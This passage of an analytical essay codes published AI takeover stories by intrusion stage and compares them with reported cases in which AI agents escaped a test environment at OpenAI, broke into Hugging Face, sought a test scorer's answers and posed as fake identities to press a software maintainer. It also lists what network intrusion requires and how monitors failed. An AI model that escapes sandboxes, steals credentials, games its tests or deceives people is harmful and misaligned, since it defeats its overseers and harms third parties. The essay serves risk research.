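- Time: unknown, because the summary gives no date for when the agents began. A specialist could add a range of working days for a human team.
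- Tools and infrastructure: software that can issue commands in the controllers' own protocols, and computers for the agents that their owners won't switch off.
- Tolerance of being noticed: very low before the attack, since one utility that raised the alarm could put the others on guard, and higher afterwards.

The exercise worked without any of this because Smith and colleagues were studying the government's response. They wanted to learn which judgements officials would try to make, and which capabilities and plans they would want to have ready. A short session with no preparation also leaves little room for forensics.

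The designers also withheld the culprit's identity in the opening turn. Players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and found that the best responses conflicted. An attack by China called for military preparations against China, while an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China. A full account of the break-in might have revealed the culprit too early.

Yet the players looked for some of what the designers had left out. They wanted to know what further attacks might come, which would require finding out what vulnerability the attackers were exploiting, and they wanted a list of the infrastructure to unplug first. In all four runs they also filled in the recovery denial stage themselves, supposing that critical systems might be too badly compromised to recover easily and asking for backups.

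### Checking the codes with a second reader

A second person should code the same text without seeing the first reader's codes. The two should agree on the list of assets beforehand, or they may code different things. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), a dataset of hand-annotated reports on real attacks, two annotators marked up the same account of a phishing campaign. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. By one measure of overlap, only 11 concerned the same passages, and the annotators agreed on eight of those.

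Once both readers have finished, Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that they code seven stories and give each story one overall code per stage. That makes 42 cells. They agree on 34 of them, or 81%, and would have agreed on 30% by chance. Then

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.81 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.73.

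A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 30% comes from how often each reader uses each code. If both mark about 40% of cells as skipped, 30% as compressed, 20% as stated and 10% as bypassed, the chance of a match is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

Specialists who classify real attacks do about as well. Cheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 between experts who independently assigned ATT&CK techniques to reports. Two researchers who checked existing ATT&CK labels for *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reached 0.67 on a version of kappa designed for graded judgements. Takeover stories contain much less detail than incident reports, so a first attempt at marking them may well score lower.

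Kappa is a poor guide to agreement when nearly every cell has the same code. The seven assets in Robot Insurgency also make 42 cells, of which 33 are skipped and nine are compressed. Two readers who used the codes in those proportions would agree on about 66% of cells by chance. If they agreed on 34 cells, kappa would be only 0.43. It is better to calculate kappa across several stories.

The readers should then discuss the cells where they differ, using the definitions to settle them, and keep a record of the original kappa. They should spend the most time on disagreements between "skipped" and "bypassed", because only a skipped stage gets a demand statement. If they still can't agree, the passage is probably ambiguous, and they should record both codes.

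### What an omission proves

Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument that a table full of skipped stages doesn't refute a story. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, they consider a person playing chess against Stockfish 17, a much stronger program. The person can't predict its moves, because that would take at least equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. In the same way, they argue, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to foresee its actions and the easier it is to foresee that it will get what it was aiming for.

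They therefore don't offer the Sable story as a prediction. *Resources for Part II* argues that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead there. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that their case rests on the arguments earlier in the book, not on the details of the story. According to *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events when they could have had Sable reach superintelligence almost at once.

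On this view, a skipped stage is a move the author couldn't predict, so it doesn't count against the conclusion. But if the details don't count as evidence, a convincingly described break-in doesn't support the conclusion either.

The argument justifies leaving out the AI's method, but not the requirements common to every method. Nobody can predict how Stockfish will win, but it must use legal moves and the pieces it has. Similarly, an AI that runs a turbine must get commands to it by some route. An author can find these requirements by working back from the assets, so a demand statement is useful even to a reader who could never guess the AI's plan.

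*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers chess games that start with unequal pieces. It puts the strength of the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 rating points and the value of a pawn at about 200. On those figures, AlphaZero would drop to about 1,500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. This estimate is calculated from ratings, not based on actual games. An AI in the real world could also acquire what it lacks as it goes along, for example by stealing a login, whereas a chess program can't steal a queen. Still, the comparison shows why the starting position matters, and demand statements roughly list what the AI in a story lacks at the start.

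Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares never present a theory that data could refute. They argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", but they don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence that nobody has built. They write mainly about what AI systems will want, particularly the claim that present training methods produce alien motives, and say little about how an AI would break into anything.

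Their complaint also applies to a story that skips a stage of an attack, because evidence about that stage can't count against the story. In the Monterrey case, Claude failed to guess a working password. That counts slightly against a story in which an AI of similar ability gets into a plant by guessing a password, but not against one that never explains how the AI got control of the plant. The second story may still be true, but it can't be tested at that stage.

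A demand statement, which says what the AI would need, makes a story partly testable. If a reader writes that the AI needs a working login on a utility's control network, the story can be checked against tests on simulated networks and evidence from real intrusions. But the story's author never agreed to that requirement and may reply that the AI found another way.

Such evidence would prove more if AI becomes powerful gradually than if it does so suddenly. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist human control only in some circumstances. If so, people should see these systems succeed at some stages and fail at others well before any takeover, and could check the demand statements one by one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AI that is too weak to take over and AI that would succeed if it tried, in which case the failures of weaker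 systems would reveal little about stronger ones.

An omission also matters more in a forecast such as *AI 2027*, where it leaves part of the prediction unsupported, than in Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story. They can give up any detail of that story and keep their conclusion, but only if the rest of their book establishes it.

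## What seven published stories state and leave out

The summary of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise skips nearly every stage before the damage, but Smith and colleagues wrote it to train officials. Six other stories give a better idea of what authors tend to explain. In four of them, an AI takes over the world or most of it. The fifth is a paper about military hacking agents that get out of control. The sixth describes a power-grid attack by human hackers. It was written for insurers and is included for comparison.

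Most of these stories contain several seizures. The codes cover only the one that the rest of the plot depends on most, so a story can explain that seizure well and barely mention the others. The codes come from a first reading. None of the authors has checked them, and no second reader has coded the stories, so there is no kappa to report. The codes for three of the stories are based on the full text. Those for the other three are based on summaries or quoted passages, so a stage missing there may well be in the original.

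### Two AIs that break in

The AI in Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) begins as an overnight experiment at a fictional technology company and comes to think of itself as "Clippy". It escapes through a badly written website it visits during training, copies itself to a rented server, and pays for more computing by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency. Then it finds an unknown flaw in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs on most servers and many household devices, and takes over about a billion machines. A few days later, people shut down large parts of the internet, which hurts them more than it hurts Clippy. Within a month, Clippy has killed almost everyone.

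The Sable story by Yudkowsky and Soares also includes a break-in, which AI in Context quotes in its list of changes. A company called Galvanic trains Sable and runs it on mathematical problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 specialised chips. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that one of the company's safeguards can't read, so an alarm doesn't go off. Later, Galvanic trains a smaller, cheaper version, and copies of Sable break in and replace the smaller model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with weights they chose. Sable also builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic occurs later in the story.

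| Stage | Gwern: a billion devices | Sable: Galvanic's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Stated: Clippy searches the internet, notices an odd bug report, and picks out devices with enough computing power | Skipped: Sable replaces the right file, with no account of how it found it |
| Initial access | Stated: the Linux flaw | Compressed: Sable's copies "break into Galvanic" |
| Privilege escalation | Stated: the same flaw gives full rights, and Clippy adds an account with a dull name | Skipped: replacing a finished model takes authority that nothing accounts for |
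| Lateral movement | Bypassed: every device has the flaw, so Clippy needn't go through one to reach another | Skipped: nothing connects the break-in to the machine that holds the weights |
| Actions on objectives | Stated: the devices run Clippy's copies and train its successor | Stated: Sable overwrites the weights |
| Recovery denial | Stated: hidden accounts, a vast number of copies, and smears against the researchers who investigate | Skipped: nothing explains why Galvanic doesn't notice and restore its own version |

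Gwern also covers how much notice an attacker can tolerate, which most authors ignore. After the escape, Clippy doesn't know whether anyone saw it leave. If nobody did, hiding for years would give it the best odds, but there is only one copy and a single discovery would be fatal, so it decides to move fast. A demand statement for this story could take its entry on tolerance of being noticed almost straight from the text.

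The explanations get thinner as Clippy moves from computers to physical things. It seizes drones by hacking "all of the cloud drone services", with little explanation of how. It uses them against a rival AI at a national laboratory, setting off safety devices that cut the building's power and data lines with explosives. The emergency response then prevents any repair. This passage covers the denial of recovery in detail but compresses the attack that precedes it. In the last scene, "the remaining ICBMs launch", with no account of who or what launched them or of any stage before the launch.

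In the quoted passages, Sable breaks into a company to alter another AI. The passages describe no attack on infrastructure in the ordinary sense, such as a power grid or water supply.

### Two AIs that start inside

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) follows U3, an AI that writes nearly all the code at OpenEye, the company that built it. U3 gets past the company's oversight, hands itself over to foreign spies, and slips onto the internet when OpenEye runs it on an insecure cloud server, and nobody notices. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between the United States and China, releases engineered diseases in 30 major cities, and outlasts the surviving governments from hidden industrial bases.

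The takeover in *AI 2027* happens in the race ending, one of the story's two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, keeps using an AI called Agent-4 after its researchers warn that it is working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. The company, the government and the armed forces give Agent-5 more and more to run. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart merge their interests in a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

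| Stage | Clymer: OpenEye's servers and beyond | *AI 2027*: OpenBrain's computing and the new factories |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Bypassed: U3 writes the company's code | Bypassed: Agent-5 has the company's messages and email |
| Initial access | Bypassed: U3 already runs on the servers | Bypassed: OpenBrain "deploys Agent-5 internally" |
| Privilege escalation | Compressed: U3 "gains covert control" | Bypassed: OpenBrain "grants Agent-5 increased autonomy" |
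| Lateral movement | Compressed: U3 "propagates itself globally" | Bypassed: officials, the military and the public all adopt it |
| Actions on objectives | Compressed: U3 "sabotages safety measures" | Stated: Agent-5 instructs factory workers through their phones and smart glasses |
| Recovery denial | Stated: war and disease destroy most of the opposition | Stated: the joint successor replaces the old AIs on both countries' chips, and it has a robot army that people couldn't defeat |

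The quotations in the U3 column come from an abstract, which may have shortened passages where Clymer explains more. The general plot is still clear. U3 needs computers, but it wins by killing people and outproducing the survivors. The outline doesn't include seizing power grids or water systems.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people hand over control, so it isn't a story of an AI seizing infrastructure by hacking. Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it expects to gain more by designing Agent-5 there than by escaping. *AI 2027* concedes in a note that a misaligned AI might try to escape, perhaps because it could act faster and without human approval outside, but considers drawbacks such as people eventually noticing more likely. Agent-5 could show its overseers faked code but doesn't, for a similar reason. Whether and how people would hand over control is a separate question from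 how an AI would break in.

*AI 2027* describes a break-in in detail, but people carry it out rather than an AI. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2. According to an appendix, the spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, an insider's administrator login gives them the rights they need, and they copy the model from 25 servers in pieces. The file is about 2.5 terabytes, and the active operation takes under two hours. The theft covers five of the six stages. The sixth, recovery denial, is unnecessary because OpenBrain can't take back a copy that is already in China.

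The most detailed intrusion in the best-known AI takeover forecast is therefore conventional espionage with human help. The AI's role is in the defense, where a monitoring agent built from an older model detects the unusual transfer and raises the alarm.

Agent-4 never attempts to escape, but a companion paper, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates the chance that OpenBrain's best model could copy itself out of its data centre at 4% in August 2027 and 30% by December. The paper's December estimate is 80% that the model could seize part of the computing power inside the data centre, so that people could regain control only by shutting the machines down, and 50% that it could seize a whole cluster, including the controls for switching it off.

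These estimates start from a poll of ten participants in an online security workshop. Their answers suggest an AI could escape once it can do roughly the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team a year. Dean then lowers the chances to account for the extreme security the companies have adopted by that point. The paper says a little about method: an AI inside the data centre might spot bugs in the defences or plant weaknesses in security code that people ask it to write. But a probability doesn't explain how a stage would be carried out, so a reader who doubts the 30% has few steps to check.

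### Two attacks that people start

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control too vaguely. They think superintelligence is too far off to be the best place to look for the danger. They expect states to build autonomous hacking agents from existing kinds of tools, and think such an agent could escape its makers and attack power, water and fuel supplies.

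Their worked example has a smaller target. A government tells its agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent finds the electoral commission's systems, gets in, and learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter lists a week before the vote. Eight days before the vote, the agent wipes the registration data and the backups.

The Lloyd's report *Business Blackout* (2015), written for the London insurance market and based on research at the University of Cambridge, describes a cyberattack on power stations in the north-eastern United States. Hackers put malware called Erebos into the stations' control rooms, where it stays hidden for months. They trigger it in July, when demand for electricity peaks. It forces 50 generators to overload and burn out, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power.

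| Stage | Dubber and Lazar: the electoral commission | Lloyd's: the generators |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Stated: the agent finds the commission's website, its internet addresses and the devices behind them | Stated: the malware looks for generators with particular weaknesses |
| Initial access | Stated: a software flaw, a deceptive email or a login from an old leak | Compressed: the hackers manage "to install malware" |
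| Privilege escalation | Stated: the agent finds more logins in the files it steals | Skipped: controlling a generator takes rights that nothing accounts for |
| Lateral movement | Stated: those logins lead to the server that holds the voter records | Stated: control rooms share a design, so the malware can reach more than 70 generators |
| Actions on objectives | Stated: the agent wipes the records | Stated: the malware disables protective systems and overloads the generators |
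| Recovery denial | Stated: it wipes the backups too, before the commission can print the lists | Stated: the utilities can't switch burnt-out generators back on |

Neither attacker in these examples takes lasting control of anything. The agent destroys records, and the hackers destroy machines. The Lloyd's story has no AI in it, so it isn't an AI takeover story either.

Dubber and Lazar go on to describe a loss of control, in which the agent spreads copies and fragments of itself across the world's networks and replaces any that defenders remove. But they don't work through an attack on a power station or a waterworks. A reader who coded the threat in their title, rather than their example, would find most of the stages missing.

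### The seven stories side by side

| Story | Text coded | Reconnaissance | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Recovery denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Full story | Stated | Stated | Stated | Bypassed | Stated | Stated |
| Clymer | Abstract and plot outline | Bypassed | Bypassed | Compressed | Compressed | Compressed | Stated |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Full story | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Stated | Stated |
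| Sable | Quoted passages | Skipped | Compressed | Skipped | Skipped | Stated | Skipped |
| Dubber and Lazar | Worked example, in full | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Published summary | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Compressed | Compressed | Skipped |
| Lloyd's | Summaries | Stated | Compressed | Skipped | Stated | Stated | Stated |

The RAND row uses the codes for the factories and the agents' own computers. Of the 42 cells, 19 are coded as stated, seven as bypassed, seven as compressed and nine as skipped.

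Privilege escalation is the stage most often missing. Three stories skip it, a fourth compresses it, and only Gwern's story and Dubber and Lazar's state it. The omission makes some sense, because a reader who has never administered a network may take "broke in" to mean full control and not notice a gap.

But whether a cell is skipped or compressed depends more on the kind of text coded than on the stage. All 16 such cells are in the four rows coded from summaries, outlines or quoted passages, and the three rows coded from full texts have none. Someone who shortens a story may drop privilege escalation because it is the dullest part. So the table is poor evidence about which stage authors themselves neglect. RAND's is the only one of those four rows where the short text is the published story.

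The gaps in the full texts are in the seizures that the table leaves out. Gwern's story explains Clippy's computer break-ins well, but not its missiles. The story about the military agent describes eight steps in its attack on an office network and none in its attack on a water supply. *AI 2027* avoids this gap because people build the factories for Agent-5 and do what it tells them. Apart from Gwern's few lines about drones, none of these three texts describes how an AI gets from a computer network into physical equipment whose owners want to keep it out.

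The seven stories don't consistently explain an AI's escape from its developer better than its later spread. Clymer gives U3 a definite escape route, the insecure server, but doesn't explain how it spreads. The Sable passages also lean towards explaining escape, with their account of the failed alarm. Dubber and Lazar mention escape only briefly, as a breakout from a development environment or a deployment that goes wrong, but spend several paragraphs on how the agent would spread and survive. Gwern explains both, Agent-4 never escapes, and RAND's summary covers neither.

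Most of the stories explain how the attacker keeps what it has gained or keeps the victim from recovering. Five rows state recovery denial, and five state actions on objectives. The methods range from wiped backups and burnt-out generators to the death of nearly everyone who might object. Gwern's story gives the most technical detail, because people in it make a serious attempt to cut Clippy off. The shutdown disconnects the companies that obey the rules, but the many remaining cables, satellites and radio links keep Clippy connected. A story can state a stage that isn't plausible, and the codes don't measure whether it would work.

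### Cells that a second reader might change

Clippy's lateral movement is coded as "bypassed" because one flaw opens every device. Gwern also describes copies using stolen logins and "hopping link by link into inaccessible resources", so another reader could reasonably code it as "compressed".

The coding of privilege escalation in *AI 2027* is open to a similar objection. People grant Agent-5 its authority, but a note suggests that Agent-4 could probably find flaws in its own servers and gain full rights on some of them. A reader who thinks the plot needs that hidden access would code the stage as "compressed". Recovery denial is disputable too. It is coded as "stated" because the AIs make themselves impossible to remove, but people also stop wanting to remove them, which looks more like a bypass.

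Dubber and Lazar use the words "escalate privileges and pivot" and then describe the agent finding logins and using them to get deeper into the network. A strict reader might call both stages compressed, since the story doesn't describe the obstacle that the new logins overcome. Gwern would then be the only author who states privilege escalation.

The initial access cell is the one most likely to be wrong for the insurers' story. The summary by the American law firm BakerHostetler, *Lloyd's Report Highlights Risk of Cyberattacks on National Power Grid*, uses the word "ultimately" when it introduces the malware, which suggests earlier attempts that the full report may describe. The recovery denial cell is also doubtful, because the same burnt-out generators count as both the objective and the obstacle to repair. The hackers don't need to keep control of the grid, so "bypassed" would be defensible.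 If this cell and the recovery denial cell for *AI 2027* both changed to "bypassed", only three of the seven stories would state recovery denial.

The codes for Clymer and Sable should change if someone finds a fuller passage. In the Sable row, "skipped" means only that the stage does not appear in the quoted sentences.

### Why the insurers' attackers fail more often

The insurers' story is most unusual in how often the hackers fail. According to BakerHostetler, their malware gets into more than 100 control rooms, but an attack is workable in only about 10% of them. Those rooms give access to more than 70 generators, and the hackers damage 50.

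The AI stories rarely include losses like these. Gwern filters the vulnerable devices by computing power but doesn't say how many devices resisted. In *AI 2027*, governments launch the failed attacks. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and gets nothing, and American attacks on the Chinese company's isolated data centre do no serious immediate damage. Agent-4 has one big failure, when its overseers catch it sabotaging their research, but the company keeps using it anyway.

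The insurers' story is also precise about the physical damage. The malware disables the systems that keep each generator in step with the grid. Ruffle (2015), who led the research, supports this with slides that include a video of a generator too badly damaged to supply power after a control signal or protective relay was compromised. The hackers attack two named zones of the American grid at the same time. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication for insurers, adds that some areas get their power back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks.

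The scenario's purpose explains much of this. Lloyd's presents it as a stress test, not a prediction, and insurers use such tests to estimate how much they might have to pay. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lloyd's Business Blackout Scenario* says that understanding severe events is a key requirement for developing cyber insurance. Payouts depend on how many machines burn out and how long the power stays off, so the scenario has to specify both. Insurance Journal reports estimated claims of $21.4 billion, rising to $71.1 billion in the most extreme version, and economic losses of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

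A story's purpose also explains which parts get less attention. An insurer pays the same for a burnt-out generator whether the hackers got in with a stolen password or an unknown flaw. A technical appendix by Lloyd's has sections on choosing targets and estimating how long the power would be off, but no section on how intruders gain rights on a control system.

Length is a weaker explanation for the omissions. Going by its contents page, the Lloyd's report spends six pages on the scenario and 14 on estimating insurance losses. Dubber and Lazar cover all six stages in less than two pages. *AI 2027* is far longer than either but describes only one break-in in that much detail. RAND's summary may be too short for a full account, but it had room for a sentence on how the agents reached the vehicles.

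An author's view of the attacker's ability probably matters more. Lloyd's could not assume that a human team would always find a way in, so the scenario needed a success rate. Dubber and Lazar argue that near-term tools are dangerous enough, so they likewise had to show what the tools would do. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody can foresee the moves of a much smarter opponent, so they have little reason to describe each one.

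The best evidence that stories give less detail as the attacker gets stronger comes from within single stories, where the author and purpose stay the same. Gwern describes each of the newly escaped Clippy's methods, including the video calls in which it poses as a customer to get more cloud computing. Once Clippy is superhuman, Gwern writes that it "already knows what needs to be done, and does it". *AI 2027* has an appendix on human spies in 2027, with file sizes and transfer times, but covers a superintelligence's release of a dozen biological weapons in 2030 in a single sentence.

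This comparison is imperfect because the later events are also further in the future and involve more physical equipment, and an author who knows computers well may know less about factories and missiles. Any of these would make the ending vaguer, even if the author thought the AI was only slightly better than a human hacker. *AI 2027*, for example, treats its forecast beyond 2026 as much less well grounded than its forecast up to then.

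The remedy for a missing stage depends on why the author left it out. An author who left it out to save space could add it on request, and one who lacked the knowledge could ask an engineer. An author who thinks humans can't foresee the attacker's methods will probably decline to add it.

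## What it takes to enter a network and spread through it

The quoted passages of the Sable story compress or skip reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement, the four stages that come before the AI's copies replace a smaller model's weights at Galvanic. We therefore need to state what each stage requires.

The table assumes that Sable attacks from outside, and that Galvanic has an office network, rented cloud computing and a separate store for its models. The times are rough judgements for a skilled human team.

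| | Reconnaissance | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An internet connection | A system that outsiders can reach, and a login or a flaw that opens it | A foothold, and a mistake or flaw that leads to higher rights | A path to the model store, and a login it accepts |
| Knowledge | Who works there, and which systems face the internet | What the login or flaw makes possible | How the company assigns rights | Which machine holds the weights, and how the networks connect |
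| Time | Hours to weeks | Minutes with a stolen login, perhaps months to find a new flaw | Hours to days | Hours to weeks |
| Tools and infrastructure | Ordinary search and scanning tools | A computer to attack from | A channel for sending commands and receiving results | The same channel, and a record of every stolen login |
| Tolerance of being noticed | High, since most of the work is invisible to the company | Low | Low | Very low, since one alarm could make the company disconnect the store |

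In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real AI company. The published accounts are detailed enough to compare with these demands.

### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not set out to attack it. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, acting by themselves over many steps, in closed-off environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some of those 198 may be impossible.

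Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service, and some found a way onto the public internet. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did a smaller share.

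Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, in about 6,280 groups, covering four and a half days. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but matching each day to a stage is a matter of judgement.

| Day | Actions | Main activity | Stage it mostly served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a channel for commands | Preparation, before the six stages |
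| 10 July | 1,135 | Studying the target | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Getting into Hugging Face, gaining rights and spreading | Initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and reaching source code | Lateral movement |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, arranging ways to return and cleaning up | Actions on objectives, with some recovery denial |

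The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. According to OpenAI, they went from that one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as a unit) in under 13 hours.

By the end they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They held credentials for the company's private network, its cloud accounts, its source code and its staff messaging system. They had downloaded four private code repositories and got into five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

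OpenAI had early warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside its research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights on it. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

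Hugging Face's security tools also produced warnings during the break-in, much of which took place over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with connecting these warnings and exposing the intrusion. But the company later acknowledged, according to noze's summary of its timeline, that nobody connected them while the attack was under way. The security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July, and the company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible.

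OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Another internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same credentials.

### What a single sentence would leave out

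A takeover story might reduce these four stages to "the agents broke into Hugging Face". A reader would code initial access as compressed and the other three stages as skipped.

The sentence would leave out how often the agents failed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. It would also leave out two months of earlier activity inside OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the same internal service, and by 26 May others had succeeded. None of those agents was planning an attack on Hugging Face, but the research model was being trained during this period and seems to have learned some of these habits then.

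The largest omission would be how the agents worked together. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people built the framework that carried results from one stage to the next, but the agents at OpenAI improvised their own. They posted stolen credentials and working methods on the message board, so an agent that joined late could start where others had stopped. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked ruining their own test results because the others might learn something. The agents also argued and got in each other's way, but METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The case fills the main gap that GTG-1002 left, since no human chose the target or approved the steps.

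Some conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. In a later test, it found that the settings it uses for ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That result measures how often models try such attacks, not whether they could succeed. A takeover story already assumes that the safeguards have failed, so the missing filters barely weaken the comparison.

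On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Without this leak, the agents would have needed another way to start. They also tried to create their own accounts, but OpenAI told METR's investigators that it had seen no attempt succeed.

The agents' aim was also modest. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. Neither aim required damaging Hugging Face or keeping access to its systems. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that when agents sent destructive commands to the company's cloud services, they always used a setting that only simulates the result.

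The agents mainly targeted one company. They used accounts at other firms, and computing rented by one customer, largely to store files or launch attacks. This falls far short of the seizure in RAND's Robot Insurgency, where the agents control equipment belonging to many organisations at once.

### Test networks without defenders

The July intrusion happened once, so it can't show how often the same agents would succeed. A cyber range, a simulated network, allows repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called "The Last Ones". It imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, and taking over the whole network requires 32 steps. According to The Decoder, an AI agent starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimates the work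 would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected further gains from a higher limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

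AISI warns that the range is easier than many real targets because it has no security staff, lacks defensive software that real companies often run, and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alerts. Each attempt starts with the agent already connected to the network, so the scores don't show whether it could break in from outside. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

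AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route to success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

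Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. So within eight months, the best models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a more secure one, but neither network had anyone responding to the attack.

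AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the frontier. The best one it tested, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. A full-length run cost an estimated $46. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the frontier's latest jumps as quickly. If they do, people will be able to run models with Zero Energy-level skills on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw them.

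### Studying a company and getting in

Current AI systems can do reconnaissance from outside a network. The agents in July worked out on their own that Hugging Face might hold material about their test, and they found the leaked credentials by searching public data. A careful company can publish less about itself, but it can't completely hide its website, staff and suppliers. A story that skips this stage is therefore only slightly less plausible, unless the target is secret.

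An outsider usually can't see inside a network. The agents in July found about 54 further destinations on Hugging Face's internal systems only after breaking in. Sable would need to know which machine holds the weights. It might have learned this while Galvanic was running it, but that isn't in the quoted passages.

Initial access depends more on the target. The agents in July combined leaked credentials with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems. Before that, they had found several previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in commercial software that OpenAI was using. Readers therefore have little reason to doubt a story merely because its AI finds a zero-day. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of test networks, leading AI systems also exploited real flaws in web software and found others that the test's designers hadn't included, though they completed only part of the tasks.

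Hugging Face was also more exposed than most companies because it has to process data that strangers upload. Its disclosure describes this as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". An attacker would have fewer ways into a company that accepts little outside data and has no leaked logins, but the July case doesn't show how much longer that attack would take.

An AI could also get in by deceiving people, as the gang did at the tile company. Agents tried this during an AISI test later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking challenges in which agents were allowed internet access and the developers' filters were off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

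In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of the 19 actions, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

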